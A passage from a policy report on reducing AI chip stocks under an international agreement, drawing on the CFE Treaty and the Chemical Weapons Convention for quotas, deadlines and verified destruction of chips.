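Software improvements are the hardest to detect because the owner doesn't have to buy or move anything. If better software lets a cluster run at 60 percent of its maximum speed instead of 40, it does 50 percent more work, which would make up for almost four years of losses at 10 percent a year. Inspectors could run the same job each year and compare the times, though an owner might deliberately use slower software during the test. The draft lets the technical body limit how fast chips operate, which would restrict the gain even if inspectors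 missed it.

### If inspectors monitor what chips do

All these calculations describe what the chips could produce if owners used them for training. If inspectors can confirm that the chips run only permitted models, wear doesn't have to offset all the progress in training methods. Scher and colleagues take this approach. Their draft treaty sets no retirement age for chips, but it lets its council limit yearly chip production to a level that allows "replacement of aging chips" and modest expansion for approved uses.

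Such monitoring protects other countries only while the owner accepts it. After three years of 10 percent annual losses and threefold annual progress, a country that expelled the inspectors could do about 20 times as much training work with its remaining chips as when the agreement began. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying chips would lengthen the time a country needs to build superintelligence after breaking the treaty. They doubt that this clearly justifies giving up the chips' peaceful uses, because they expect tracking and monitoring to be feasible.

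The proposed limits on research would help too, but losing 10 percent of chips a year offsets only 11 percent yearly progress in methods. At the replacement rate for Delta's H100s, wear would offset less than 1 percent. Wear would also remove few hidden chips. At the same rate, about 96 percent of them would still work after five years, and the owner could use parts from the failed ones for repairs.

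## Reducing chips and data centers by quota and date

Chips wear out too slowly to keep up with a falling cap, so the parties may have to set how much each country must remove and by when. The most detailed precedent is the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, signed on November 19, 1990. They agreed to cut their heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains until both alliances were within the same limits.

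### Equal ceilings for unequal armies

The limits in the table come from the treaty text on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website. The holdings that countries declared at signature come from FAS's *Reduction Years*, a chapter of an official US history.

| Class | Ceiling for each alliance | NATO held | NATO had to remove | Warsaw Pact held | Warsaw Pact had to remove | Limit for any one country |
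|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 20,000 | 25,091 | 5,949 | 33,191 | 13,191 | 13,300 |
| Armored combat vehicles | 30,000 | 34,453 | 4,631 | 42,949 | 12,949 | 20,000 |
| Artillery | 20,000 | 20,620 | 2,334 | 26,953 | 6,953 | 13,700 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,939 | 0 | 8,372 | 1,572 | 5,150 |
| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,736 | 0 | 1,701 | 0 | 1,500 |

The Warsaw Pact had to remove 34,665 items and NATO 12,914. NATO's total was higher than the ceilings required because its members set themselves lower limits. Most of the equipment NATO had to remove came from the former East Germany.

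No country could hold more than about a third of the two alliances' combined limit, so the Soviet Union could keep up to 13,300 tanks, with 6,700 left for its allies. Lower regional limits stopped an alliance from massing its forces near the border. In the center of the continent, each alliance could have only 7,500 tanks in active units. A chip agreement could likewise limit the chips at each site as well as in each country.

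For each class of weapon, a country calculated what it owed with this formula:

amount to remove = holdings at signature or at entry into force, whichever is larger − the country's limit

A country that acquired more weapons after signing therefore had to remove more, but a country that moved weapons away after signing still had to remove the original number.

The treaty took effect on July 17, 1992. Each country had to complete at least 25 percent of its reductions within 16 months of that date, 60 percent within 28 months and all of them within 40 months. The percentages applied to each class of weapon separately, so a country could not put off scrapping tanks by scrapping artillery first. For the first 120 days, each country could remove weapons at no more than two sites at once, instead of the usual limit of 20, so most weapons stayed in place while other countries checked the declared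 numbers.

### What counted as removal

The Federation of American Scientists' *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Reduction of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* lists the accepted methods of reduction. It sets no limit on how much equipment a country may destroy, but strictly limits the use of other methods. The percentages below are shares of the country's own limit for that class of equipment.

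| Alternative to destruction | Weapons | Most that a country could count |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to civilian use | Tanks | 5.7%, up to 750, or 150 if that is more |
| Conversion to civilian use | Armored combat vehicles | 15%, up to 3,000, or 150 if that is more |
| Static display, as in a museum | All five classes | 1%, or 8 items if that is more |
| Use as targets in training | Tanks and armored combat vehicles | 2.5% |
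| Use as targets in training | Self-propelled artillery | 50 pieces |
| Teaching crews on the ground | Aircraft and helicopters | 5% |

The Soviet Union was limited to 13,150 tanks and originally had to remove 7,575. It could convert, display or use for target practice about 1,200 of those, or 16 percent, and had to destroy nearly all the rest.

A tank could become a bulldozer, a crane, a fire engine or one of 11 other kinds of civilian vehicle. Workers first had to remove the turret, disable the gun and cut away the armor on top of the hull. An owner that then abandoned the conversion had to destroy the vehicle. Owners could reuse parts that the protocol did not list, which reduced waste.

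Most countries cut their weapons apart with torches, according to another chapter of the US history on the Federation of American Scientists site. Poland dropped an eight-ton wrecking ball on many of its weapons. The protocol also allowed explosives and crushing, but countries avoided both because they cost more and worked less well.

NATO members could also give surplus weapons to allies with room under their limits, and those allies took on the duty to remove an equal number. The United States gave 1,994 tanks to four allies, including 932 to Turkey, and had only 639 destroyed, all of them old M-47s. These transfers let the alliance scrap old equipment while keeping better equipment in service. A chip agreement could allow similar transfers if it counted computing power instead of chips.

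### The equipment moved east of the Urals

The formula did not cover weapons that had left the area before the treaty was signed. Between January 1989 and November 1990, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991). These 57,300 items exceeded the 34,665 that the whole Warsaw Pact had to remove.

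The Federation of American Scientists' *The CFE Treaty*, a US congressional account, attributes the move to cuts in the Soviet army, the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe, and the Soviet military's wish to avoid destroying the equipment. American officials had expected the treaty to make the Soviet Union destroy some 100,000 items. The move broke no rule, but some countries said it circumvented the treaty, and ratification stalled.

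In June 1991 the Soviet Union pledged to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons it had moved, about a quarter of the total, by the end of 1995. It also promised not to store the rest in sets ready to equip whole units. The pledge was politically but not legally binding, and other countries could check the destruction only by satellite.

As the deadline approached, Russia had destroyed only 4,458 items and said it lacked the money to finish, the Jamestown Foundation reported. In 1996 Russia offered new terms, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996). One accepted method was to leave tanks outdoors with their hatches open until the weather ruined them, and let foreign experts examine a sample. Russia finished destroying the tanks twelve years after the pledge, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia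 Finishes Destroying Tanks*.

Chips are far easier to move than tanks. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips weigh roughly as much as 40 tanks. An AI agreement should therefore cover each member's entire territory and any chips its companies own abroad. It should also base reductions on holdings at an early cut-off date.

### Weapons that changed hands

The Soviet Union also left out more than 6,000 items inside the treaty area, arguing that the treaty did not cover them because they belonged to organizations such as the naval infantry, coastal defense and missile forces. The other 21 signatories rejected this argument, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*.

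The settlement let both sides keep their legal positions. The Soviet Union capped the weapons held by its naval infantry and coastal defense forces and agreed to offset them by removing 933 tanks, 1,725 armored combat vehicles and 1,080 pieces of artillery. It had to deal with half of those tanks inside the treaty area. Half came to 466.5, and Soviet negotiators, who called it "absurd" to destroy half a tank, accepted 467.

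A government could make the same argument about AI chips held by its military or intelligence services. If the agreement exempted those chips, the government could reassign civilian ones to an exempt agency. It is safer to count every chip, whoever holds it, and negotiate separate inspection rules for secret sites.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the new states divided its weapons and obligations in May 1992, but the reductions they declared that December fell 1,789 tanks and 819 armored combat vehicles short of the Soviet total. Some equipment was in the hands of armed groups, and nobody claimed the broken vehicles that Russian troops had left behind. Armenia and Azerbaijan wanted credit for weapons lost in battle, which the treaty did not allow. AI companies can also split up, merge or go bankrupt. If the duty to remove a chip is tied to its serial number, the duty passes to whoever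 acquires the chip.

### Results, and the end of the treaty

By May 1996 the parties had removed more than 58,000 items, over 10,000 more than they had to remove under the terms at signature. Some had missed the deadline, but both groups of countries were below their ceilings in every class. In November 1995 NATO held 57,194 items and the eastern group held 73,619, and each group had a ceiling of 78,800 across all classes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Residual Levels*.

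The end of the Cold War made these cuts much easier. Russia, Poland and Ukraine removed more than they had to because they wanted to save money, and the United States was already bringing forces home. AI companies, by contrast, want more chips. The treaty is good evidence that cutting in stages by prescribed methods can work, but weaker evidence that owners will accept deep cuts in something they want to expand.

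Russia suspended its participation in the CFE treaty in 2007 and withdrew on November 7, 2023, according to Meduza's *NATO condemns Russia’s withdrawal from Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2023). Malay Mail's *Nato allies condemn Russia’s withdrawal from CFE treaty, will suspend its operation* (2023) reported that Russia blamed NATO's enlargement. The allies responded by suspending the treaty. The American suspension took effect on December 7, according to Sullivan's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on United States Suspension* (2023).

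The ceilings balanced two alliances, but one dissolved in 1991 and several of its members later joined the other. An AI agreement that set ceilings for blocs could become outdated in the same way. Limits set for each country, and reviewed whenever a country changes partners, would last longer.

### The same methods for chips

Most of the CFE methods have a rough equivalent for chips. The most important consideration is how quickly an owner could undo each one if the agreement collapsed.

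| CFE method | Equivalent for chips | How the owner could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Destruction | Breaking up the processors | Only by obtaining new chips |
| Guarded storage | Sealing the chips in a store with guards from both sides | By seizing the store, possibly within days |
| Conversion to civilian use | Moving the chips to permitted work at a monitored site | By expelling the inspectors and changing the software |
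| Conversion after cutting the armor | Retrofitting the chips so that they can do only permitted work | By removing or defeating the added hardware |
| Use as training targets | Using up the chips in tests of tamper-resistant hardware | Only by obtaining new chips |
| Transfer to an ally | Selling the chips to a member below its limit | By buying them back or renting them |

Owners will prefer the reversible methods because they preserve more of a chip's value. The CFE drafters faced the same pressure and allowed only limited conversion.

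Under the CFE Treaty, stored tanks still counted toward the overall ceiling of 20,000, of which only 16,500 could be in active units. A chip agreement could likewise set one limit for all chips and a lower one for chips in use. The treaty also required each storage site to have a continuous fence with no more than three gates. Countries could take out a few weapons for repair without notice. For any other removal, they had to give 42 days' notice and, in most cases, return the weapons within another 42 days.

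That allowance would be far too generous for chips. In 42 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their maximum speed could complete a training run of 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Sealed chips should leave storage only to be destroyed or moved to permitted work that both sides have approved.

### Retrofitting existing chips

Aarne and Petrie hope owners could send in some existing chips after the census to be fitted with the tamper-resistant processor planned for new ones. This processor could also block forbidden work.

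Rival governments would have to trust the added hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each side could supply its own processor, and the device would lock itself if the two gave different results. The protective case could have several layers, each made by a different side. They think the idea would still be viable even if the duplication raised the added cost from 5 to 10 percent.

Existing commercial security hardware could be adapted sooner, but Aarne and Petrie expect much of it to be too weak, because its makers designed it for lower stakes and often under pressure to release products quickly. The physical case is the hardest part, because experts can check a processor's logical design more thoroughly than a case's resistance to tampering. Inspectors would still have to examine a random sample of chips, and the devices could log every period without power so that owners would have to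 explain it.

Slowing the links between machines would be a simpler retrofit, and Scher and colleagues already allow it in their draft. Workers could replace switches and cables without opening the chips, but an owner with spare parts could reverse the change just as easily.

Old chips may not be worth retrofitting. A retrofit makes sense if it costs less than the value of the permitted work the chip can still do before its retirement date. Otherwise the owner may as well destroy the chip.

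### A two-country example

Suppose country A has 100 units of computing power and country B has 15, close to the present ratio between the United States and China. One unit could be 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the ceiling is 10 units each, A must remove 90 and B must remove 5. The table applies the CFE deadlines and compares the result with cutting both countries by the same percentage. That cut would have to be 83 percent to leave the same total of 20 units.

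| Months after the start | A, equal ceilings | B, equal ceilings | A's lead | A, equal percentages | B, equal percentages | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 15 | 6.7 times | 100 | 15 | 6.7 times |
| 16 | 77.5 | 13.75 | 5.6 times | 79.3 | 11.9 | 6.7 times |
| 28 | 46 | 12 | 3.8 times | 50.4 | 7.6 | 6.7 times |
| 40 | 10 | 10 | none | 17.4 | 2.6 | 6.7 times |

Country A would object to equal ceilings, because it would make 95 percent of the cuts and lose its whole lead. It would also worry about hidden chips. If B hid five of its 15 units, it could declare ten, remove nothing, and end up with 15 units to A's ten. With equal percentages, the same deception would leave B with 6.7 units and A with 17.4.

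Country B would object to equal percentages because they preserve A's lead and leave B with only 2.6 units for all its permitted work. Under equal ceilings, B would object mainly to the timing, because A would still have almost four times as much computing power after 28 months. B might ask A to reduce to 15 units before B removes anything.

The parties could also agree on unequal ceilings. The Washington Naval Treaty's 5-to-3 ratio between the United States and Japan would give A 12.5 units and B 7.5. Country A would still lead, but by much less, and B would keep half of its original stock.

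A 40-month schedule is too slow if owners can use the remaining chips for unmonitored training. A faster schedule has deadlines after 4, 8 and 12 months. The next table shows how much training work A could do if methods improved threefold a year, measured against the methods in use at the start.

| Reductions completed | A's remaining units | A's training work, 40-month schedule | A's training work, 12-month schedule |
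|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 77.5 | 335 | 112 |
| 60% | 46 | 597 | 96 |
| 100% | 10 | 389 | 30 |

On the CFE schedule, A would destroy 90 percent of its chips but could then do almost four times as much training work as before. The 12-month schedule would cut its training capacity by 70 percent, but that capacity would return to its original level within about another 13 months unless the ceiling kept falling or the agreement slowed research.

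Retrofitting would make the cuts less costly. If A destroyed 60 units and retrofitted 30 to run only permitted models, it would keep 3 million H100-equivalents for ordinary business, which is enough for a great deal of it. But if A could reverse the retrofit, it would have 40 units to B's 10. The CFE Treaty limited conversions of armored vehicles to 15 percent of the ceiling. A similar limit would let A retrofit only 1.5 units.

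Chips have more valuable civilian uses than old tanks, so a higher limit may be reasonable. The parties could start with a low limit and raise it if tests show that the retrofits resist tampering. Aarne and Petrie propose a similar adjustment for chips without the special processor, which would allow larger clusters if oversight works well and only smaller ones if it does not.

### Keeping the chips under AI 2040's Plan A

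In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, published *AI 2040: Plan A*. It recommends a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Executive summary*, an unofficial summary by hardlyworking1, describes the steps. Countries declare their computing power and pause all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips do only inference. After long negotiations, training resumes, and companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, but not to the weights.

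Retrofitted chips or monitored sites could enforce the inference-only pause. The plan doesn't require deep cuts in the existing stock, and countries later build many more data centers. In the example, A could keep all 100 of its units and B all 15. This avoids a dispute over who destroys what, but leaves both countries able to resume training quickly if the deal fails.

The plan proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would build its new data centers in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each country's forces could easily reach the other's sites. If the deal collapsed, each owner would be expected to destroy its own chips rather than let the rival capture them.

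The arrangement could fail if an owner hesitated to destroy the chips or a rival seized them first. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, argues that building more data centers makes sense only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both the monitoring and the destruction are reliable. If the deal ended and the chips survived, AI research would go faster than if fewer data centers had been built. The arrangement applies to new sites abroad, so chips already at home would need a separate rule.

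Another criticism is that limits on large clusters cannot stop researchers from finding a method that needs little computing power. A commenter on the announcement wanted penalties for spreading such methods. Others replied that the plan already tries to slow research on algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter favored severe limits on chip supply instead of more data centers, and thought this alone could often gain 15 to 30 years.

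The plan's writers expect strong opposition from leading AI companies. China may object too, since keeping all existing chips would preserve the American lead. According to the summary, the scenario assumes the United States acts in its own and the world's best interests, so it doesn't show how to win American support.

For existing chips, the plan works best as a short freeze while governments negotiate. An agreement that relied on it for years would need strong evidence that no one could return the chips to forbidden work.

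### What to do with data center sites

A quota on chips does not cover the building, power lines and cooling that remain when the chips are removed. These last much longer than a generation of chips and can be used for new ones. The CFE Treaty allowed each alliance to keep 740 vehicles that lay bridges for tanks in active units. Each alliance had to store the rest but did not have to destroy any. An AI agreement could similarly restrict the use of a site without requiring its demolition.

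An empty site's potential computing power also grows as chips become more efficient. An H100 needs roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a 100-megawatt site can run about 70,000 of them. If computing per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, new chips at the same site could match more than 700,000 H100s after five years.

Each site therefore needs a power limit as well as a chip limit. If its owner removes nine-tenths of the chips, the site needs only about a tenth of its former power, and the electricity company can reduce the connection to match. Workers could move the spare transformers to a guarded store. Large transformers are hard to hide and often take more than a year to replace, so storing them would slow a return to full capacity at little cost. Unless the owner kept the same approved chips, the parties would have to lower the power limit at each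 review as chips became more efficient.

Owners could still use the buildings for ordinary servers, data storage or AI work within the limits. Inspectors would have to keep checking that new AI chips had not replaced the ordinary servers. For a site under construction on the cut-off date, the agreement could let the owner finish the building but delay its power connection until the planned chips fit under the national ceiling.

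Country A would also have to decide where to keep its last ten units. It could put a million H100-equivalents in one site or 100,000 in each of ten. A single site would need fewer inspectors, and the country could remove most of the power supply from the other nine. But the chips at the single site could finish a forbidden training run about ten times faster than those at any one of the smaller sites. One large site is probably better if inspectors can reliably monitor the work. Otherwise, the chips should be spread over several sites that have slow links between them and only enough power for the chips they hold.

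## Destroying under inspection, and what follows a missed deadline

A quota works only if inspectors can confirm that owners have destroyed the excess, and the parties also need a plan for work that runs late. The Chemical Weapons Convention has the longest record on both. It took effect on April 29, 1997, and its 193 members have promised to declare all their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council supervises the work, and a yearly conference of all members makes the main decisions.

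Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons ten years after the Chemical Weapons Convention's original deadline, and the United States finished sixteen years after it, yet the treaty survived. Chips should be much faster to destroy than nerve gas, but their owners will have stronger reasons to keep them.

### Declaring the weapons and destroying them in stages

The OPCW's *A. Declarations*, part of the Convention's Verification Annex, required each country to report the total quantity of each chemical, the coordinates and layout of each store, and the number and type of munitions inside. Each country also had to list transfers to or from other countries since 1946 if they exceeded one ton of a chemical in a year, so inspectors could compare one country's account with another's.

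Once a country had declared its weapons, it could move them only to a destruction plant. It could maintain them in the meantime, but could not replace the chemical or the casing. It could choose how to destroy them, provided the result was "essentially irreversible", but it could not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits.

The annex puts weapons made with the most dangerous chemicals, such as sarin, VX and mustard agent, in Category 1. The table applies the deadlines for that category to a stock of 40,000 metric tons, about what Russia declared.

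| Years after the treaty took effect | Minimum share destroyed | Tons destroyed, from a stock of 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 400 |
| 5 | 20% | 8,000 |
| 7 | 45% | 18,000 |
| 10 | 100% | 40,000 |

The schedule left 55 percent of the work for the last three years, because owners first had to build and test their plants. Less dangerous chemicals and empty munitions had a five-year deadline, with equal amounts due each year.

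### Leveling out

The annex bases this schedule on "levelling out", the principle that owners' stocks should become more equal as destruction proceeds, so that no country feels less secure. The effect is weak for weapons because every owner destroys the same percentage. Russia declared about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000. After each had destroyed 45 percent, Russia would have had 22,000 tons left and the United States 15,400. The gap would have shrunk from 12,000 tons to 6,600, but Russia would still have had 1.4 times as much.

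The OPCW's *Part V*, which covers the factories that made the weapons, has a stronger version. Members agree on a level of production capacity for the end of the eighth year. Each owner removes everything above that level in two equal steps, and the rest by the end of the tenth year. The table shows two imaginary countries with an agreed level of 20 units.

| End of year | Larger owner | Smaller owner | Larger owner's lead |
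|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 40 | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 60 | 30 | 2 times |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | none |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none |

The choice between cutting by equal percentages and cutting to an agreed level matters more for chips than it did for chemical weapons. Chemical weapons were to be destroyed completely, and equal percentages eventually bring every country to zero. A chip agreement would leave each country with some chips, so only an agreed level would make their stocks equal. Countries with more chips would then have to accept most of the cuts, as with the equal ceilings in the CFE Treaty.

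### Inspecting destruction

Inspectors followed each weapon from the store to the end of the process. They could visit a store on 48 hours' notice, choose which items to examine and attach tags that would show any tampering. Before each shipment, the owner gave the inspectors at the destruction plant at least four hours' written notice of the types and quantities on board. The inspectors counted the weapons on arrival, stayed throughout destruction to watch in person and with instruments, and confirmed that the metal parts were unusable.

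Preparation took much longer than any single inspection. The OPCW had to draft an inspection plan at least 270 days before a plant started, visit the plant at least 240 days before, and get access to install and test equipment at least 60 days before. After each period of destruction, the OPCW confirmed the country's own figures. Under the OPCW's *Article IV*, the country had 30 days after destroying its last weapon to certify that it had finished.

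### Production plants and research samples

Owners had to close their weapons factories before destroying them. They disconnected equipment, blocked pipes with metal plates and cut off road and rail access for heavy loads. A country could temporarily turn a factory into a destruction plant, but restarting production there had to take at least as long as it would at a closed factory.

A country could also ask to convert a factory permanently to peaceful work. It had to destroy all the specialized equipment, remove the features that set the buildings apart from ordinary ones, and finish within six years of the treaty's start. For the next ten years, inspectors could enter the factory at any time. Members declared 97 factories and converted 23 of them.

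The MIRI draft has a more lenient rule for chip factories. Monitoring ends once the technical body is satisfied that the owner has closed the factory or converted it to other work. A drafter could instead copy the ten years of access, because an owner could bring in new equipment after the inspectors left. The restart-time test would also suit data centers, since it applies regardless of which equipment the owner has removed.

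The Convention lets countries keep small amounts of the most dangerous chemicals, for example to test gas masks and antidotes. Part VI of the annex to the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* limits each country to one ton in total for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Most production must take place in a single small facility, where no reaction vessel may exceed 100 liters. A chip agreement could similarly let each country keep a few chips of a banned type at one declared site to test inspection methods, up to a national limit. Without that limit, many small research collections could add up to a large cluster.

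### Missed deadlines

Members could ask to postpone the final deadline by up to five years, to April 29, 2012. They had to apply at least a year before the original deadline, explain the delay and submit a new plan. If the conference agreed, they had to report on progress every 90 days. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) gives the declared amounts and extensions in the table. The amounts for India and South Korea are estimates by outsiders.

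| Country | Declared (tons) | Deadline after any extension | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albania | 16 | April 2007 | July 2007 |
| South Korea | about 2,000 | December 2008 | July 2008 |
| India | about 2,000 | April 2009 | March 2009 |
| Libya | about 1,400 | April 2012 | late 2017 |
| Russia | about 40,000 | April 2012 | September 2017 |
| United States | about 28,000 | April 2012 | July 2023 |

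By the end of 2011, four months before the extended deadline, Russia had destroyed 60 percent of its stock and the United States 90 percent. Workers at the Blue Grass depot in Kentucky destroyed the last American weapon, a rocket filled with sarin, on July 7, 2023. This met a later American commitment to finish by September 30, according to Israel National News. The OPCW (2023) announced on July 7 that it had verified the destruction of 72,304 tons since 1997, all the stockpiles its members had declared.

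Russia was late mainly because it lacked money. Under Article IV, the owner pays for destroying its weapons and normally for the inspections. Russia's first destruction plant opened only in December 2002, more than two years after the 1 percent deadline. Foreign governments helped pay. In 2002, G8 leaders pledged to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure or destroy dangerous weapons and materials, including chemical weapons. The United States spent about $1 billion on a destruction plant at Shchuchye in Siberia.

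The United States had the money but faced legal and political obstacles. Congress banned the army from moving the weapons between states, so each storage site on the mainland needed its own plant. Many residents opposed burning chemical weapons near their homes, and Congress told the army to study other methods for the sites in Colorado and Kentucky. Those two sites held about a tenth of the stock, but they did not start destroying their weapons until 2015 and 2019, respectively. The whole program cost around $40 billion, or about $1.4 million a ton.

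Smaller owners had different problems. Albania's incinerator reportedly burned out, and the government told the OPCW two days before the deadline that it would be late. In Libya, a heating unit broke in February 2011, sanctions then blocked imports of parts, and a civil war began.

### Why the treaty survived

By 2011 it was clear that Russia and the United States would miss the extended deadline, and the treaty didn't allow another extension. Changing the ten-year limit would have required a formal amendment, which any member could block. Members could also have suspended the late countries' rights or referred the matter to the United Nations, but the Executive Council didn't consider sanctions a workable response.

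In December 2011 the conference used its general power to decide on treaty matters. It told Russia, the United States and Libya to finish in the shortest time possible, submit plans with completion dates, report regularly and host visits by other members. The decision did not declare any country in violation. Iran objected to this omission and wanted a strict new time limit, a report to the United Nations and a special conference to review progress. *The OPCW's Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes the result as an informal noncompliance procedure, meant to bring countries back into compliance without formal punishment.

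The procedure probably worked because nobody gained from the delay. Inspectors already knew where the remaining weapons were and could tell if anyone moved them. Russia and the United States kept destroying their weapons and had little military use for those that remained. The American broadcaster VOA called the US stockpile "obsolete". But a country that had to destroy a million working AI chips would gain from every month of delay if it could keep using them.

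### The weapons Syria did not declare

Syria's case was different because Syria hid weapons. It joined the Convention in 2013, and other countries destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014. Inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production plants that Syria had declared. Yet sarin attacks in Syria continued, including in March 2017.

In 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the sites linked to the 2017 attacks. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the conference suspended several of its rights. Members punished Syria for concealing weapons, although they had tolerated years of delay in destroying declared ones.

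Inspectors learned much more after a new government took power in December 2024. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), Syria had declared 26 locations, but more than 100 others may have been involved. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 locations. That month they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets and thousands of pages of documents. Of the 26 problems they had identified in Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 remained unresolved. Near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a site that Syria had reported to the OPCW.

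In August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Reuters' *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) describes this as the first verified destruction of chemical munitions in Syria since 2014. In November the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, cited "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two days later Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026). But Syria's ambassador to the OPCW doubts that the country can ever produce a completely accurate declaration, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*.

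A certificate of destruction therefore proves only that a particular item is gone, not that the original list was complete, so inspectors need to keep looking for hidden items after the last declared one has been destroyed. The new Syrian government also inherited the duty to destroy whatever its predecessor had hidden. Article IV requires members to report, secure and destroy weapons they discover later, and a chip agreement needs the same rule.

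### Certifying the destruction of chips

The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until they are certified destroyed. In the version on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, this rule also covers surplus and retired chips. The same paragraph, Article V(7), restricts salvage and forbids owners from destroying chips without supervision. Inspectors must oversee the destruction, approve the method and record the result in a certificate. The draft leaves the methods to an annex that has not been written yet.

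The ban on unsupervised destruction is useful because destruction is hard to verify afterward. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its banned weapons without inspectors or complete records. Inspectors spent years trying to establish how many it had destroyed, and other governments continued to suspect that Iraq had hidden some. Without the ban, a chip owner could claim to have destroyed a cluster that it had moved to a secret site.

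The table suggests checks that the missing annex could require.

| Stage | What the inspector does | Deception this would expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | Compares the serial number with the register and tests the chip | A fake chip with a copied label |
| On the way to the shredder | Seals the server or crate and counts the chips at each handover | A swap after the test |
| Destruction | Confirms that the machine has broken the processor and every memory stack | Reuse of intact parts |
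| Afterward | Weighs the remains and follows them to a smelter | Removal of chips or parts before shredding |
| Certificate | Records the serial number, date, place and method, and signs with an official from the other side | Claiming credit twice for one chip |

The serial number alone is weak evidence because an owner can copy a label. Inspectors can test H100s more reliably because each contains a secret key that Nvidia installed during manufacturing. An inspector can send a working chip a random number and check that it returns a valid signature. The server must be cut off from every network during the test, or a fake chip could pass the number to the real one elsewhere and return the real chip's signature.

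Broken chips can't sign anything, so an owner could collect defective chips from a factory, label them falsely, hand them over for destruction and keep the working ones. Inspectors should compare the share of chips presented as broken with normal failure rates. The University of Illinois replaced less than 1 percent of its chips a year, so an owner who presented 10 percent as broken would have to explain why the rate was so high.

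If testing every chip took too long, inspectors could test a random sample. Suppose an owner replaced 500 chips in a large shipment with fakes. By the same formula as for false register entries, testing 1 percent of the shipment would catch at least one fake about 99 percent of the time. If the owner replaced only 100, the chance would fall to 63 percent. An owner who kept 100 real H100s this way could complete a training run at MIRI's cap in under ten months, even at 40 percent of the chips' maximum speed. Testing 5 percent of the shipment would catch at least one of the 100 fakes about 99 percent of the time.

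The owner must destroy both the processor and its memory. The Convention has a similar rule for binary weapons, which mix two less dangerous chemicals to make a poison. An owner that destroys one chemical must also destroy a matching amount of the other. Breaking the silicon is enough to destroy a chip, because nobody can repair a processor cracked across its circuits. Disabling chips through software would be a poor substitute, because the owner might later reverse it.

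### How long a million chips would take

Owners could destroy chips at the data center with truck-mounted shredders, which would reduce the risk of theft on the road. At about $31,000 each, a crate of 100 H100s is worth $3.1 million. The time to process *N* chips depends on the number of destruction lines *L*, the chips each line handles in an hour *r*, and the hours it runs each day *h*:

days = N / (L × r × h)

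The table assumes that a million chips are destroyed on lines that run 16 hours a day. Each line has a team that checks the seals, scans the serial numbers and watches the shredder.

| Time for each chip | Chips per line each hour | One line | 10 lines | 50 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes, with a test of every chip | 10 | 17 years | 625 days | 125 days |
| 2 minutes, with sample tests done beforehand | 30 | 5.7 years | 208 days | 42 days |
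| 30 seconds, with barcode scans of whole crates | 120 | 1.4 years | 52 days | 10 days |

These rates are assumptions, because nobody has published a trial of supervised chip destruction at this scale. At these rates, the number of teams matters much more than the speed of the shredder.

Removing the chips may take longer than destroying them. A million H100s fill 125,000 servers, at eight chips per server. If two technicians need an hour to take out a server and remove its chips, 500 technicians working eight hours a day could remove 16,000 chips a day and finish in about two months. Fifty lines at the middle rate could shred 24,000 chips a day.

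Three inspectors and two operators on each line, working in two shifts, would add 500 people. At $1,000 per person per day, labor for the whole operation would cost around $60 million, or $60 a chip. That is a tiny fraction of the chips' value, so the parties could reasonably copy the Convention's rule that the owner pays. Compensation for the lost chips is a separate, much larger expense.

Larger cuts also seem feasible. In the two-country example, country A had to destroy 9 million H100-equivalents, possibly within a year. If all were H100s, this would take 52 lines at the middle rate and about 770 technicians. Destroying newer chips would take fewer people, because each chip counts as several H100-equivalents.

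### Which delays would recur

The most expensive delays in destroying chemical weapons came from building special plants and from public fear of poison gas. Destroying chips requires neither special plants nor protective suits. Shredding them produces harmful dust and metal waste, but recycling companies already handle similar material. If a shredder broke down, as Albania's incinerator did, the owner could rent another.

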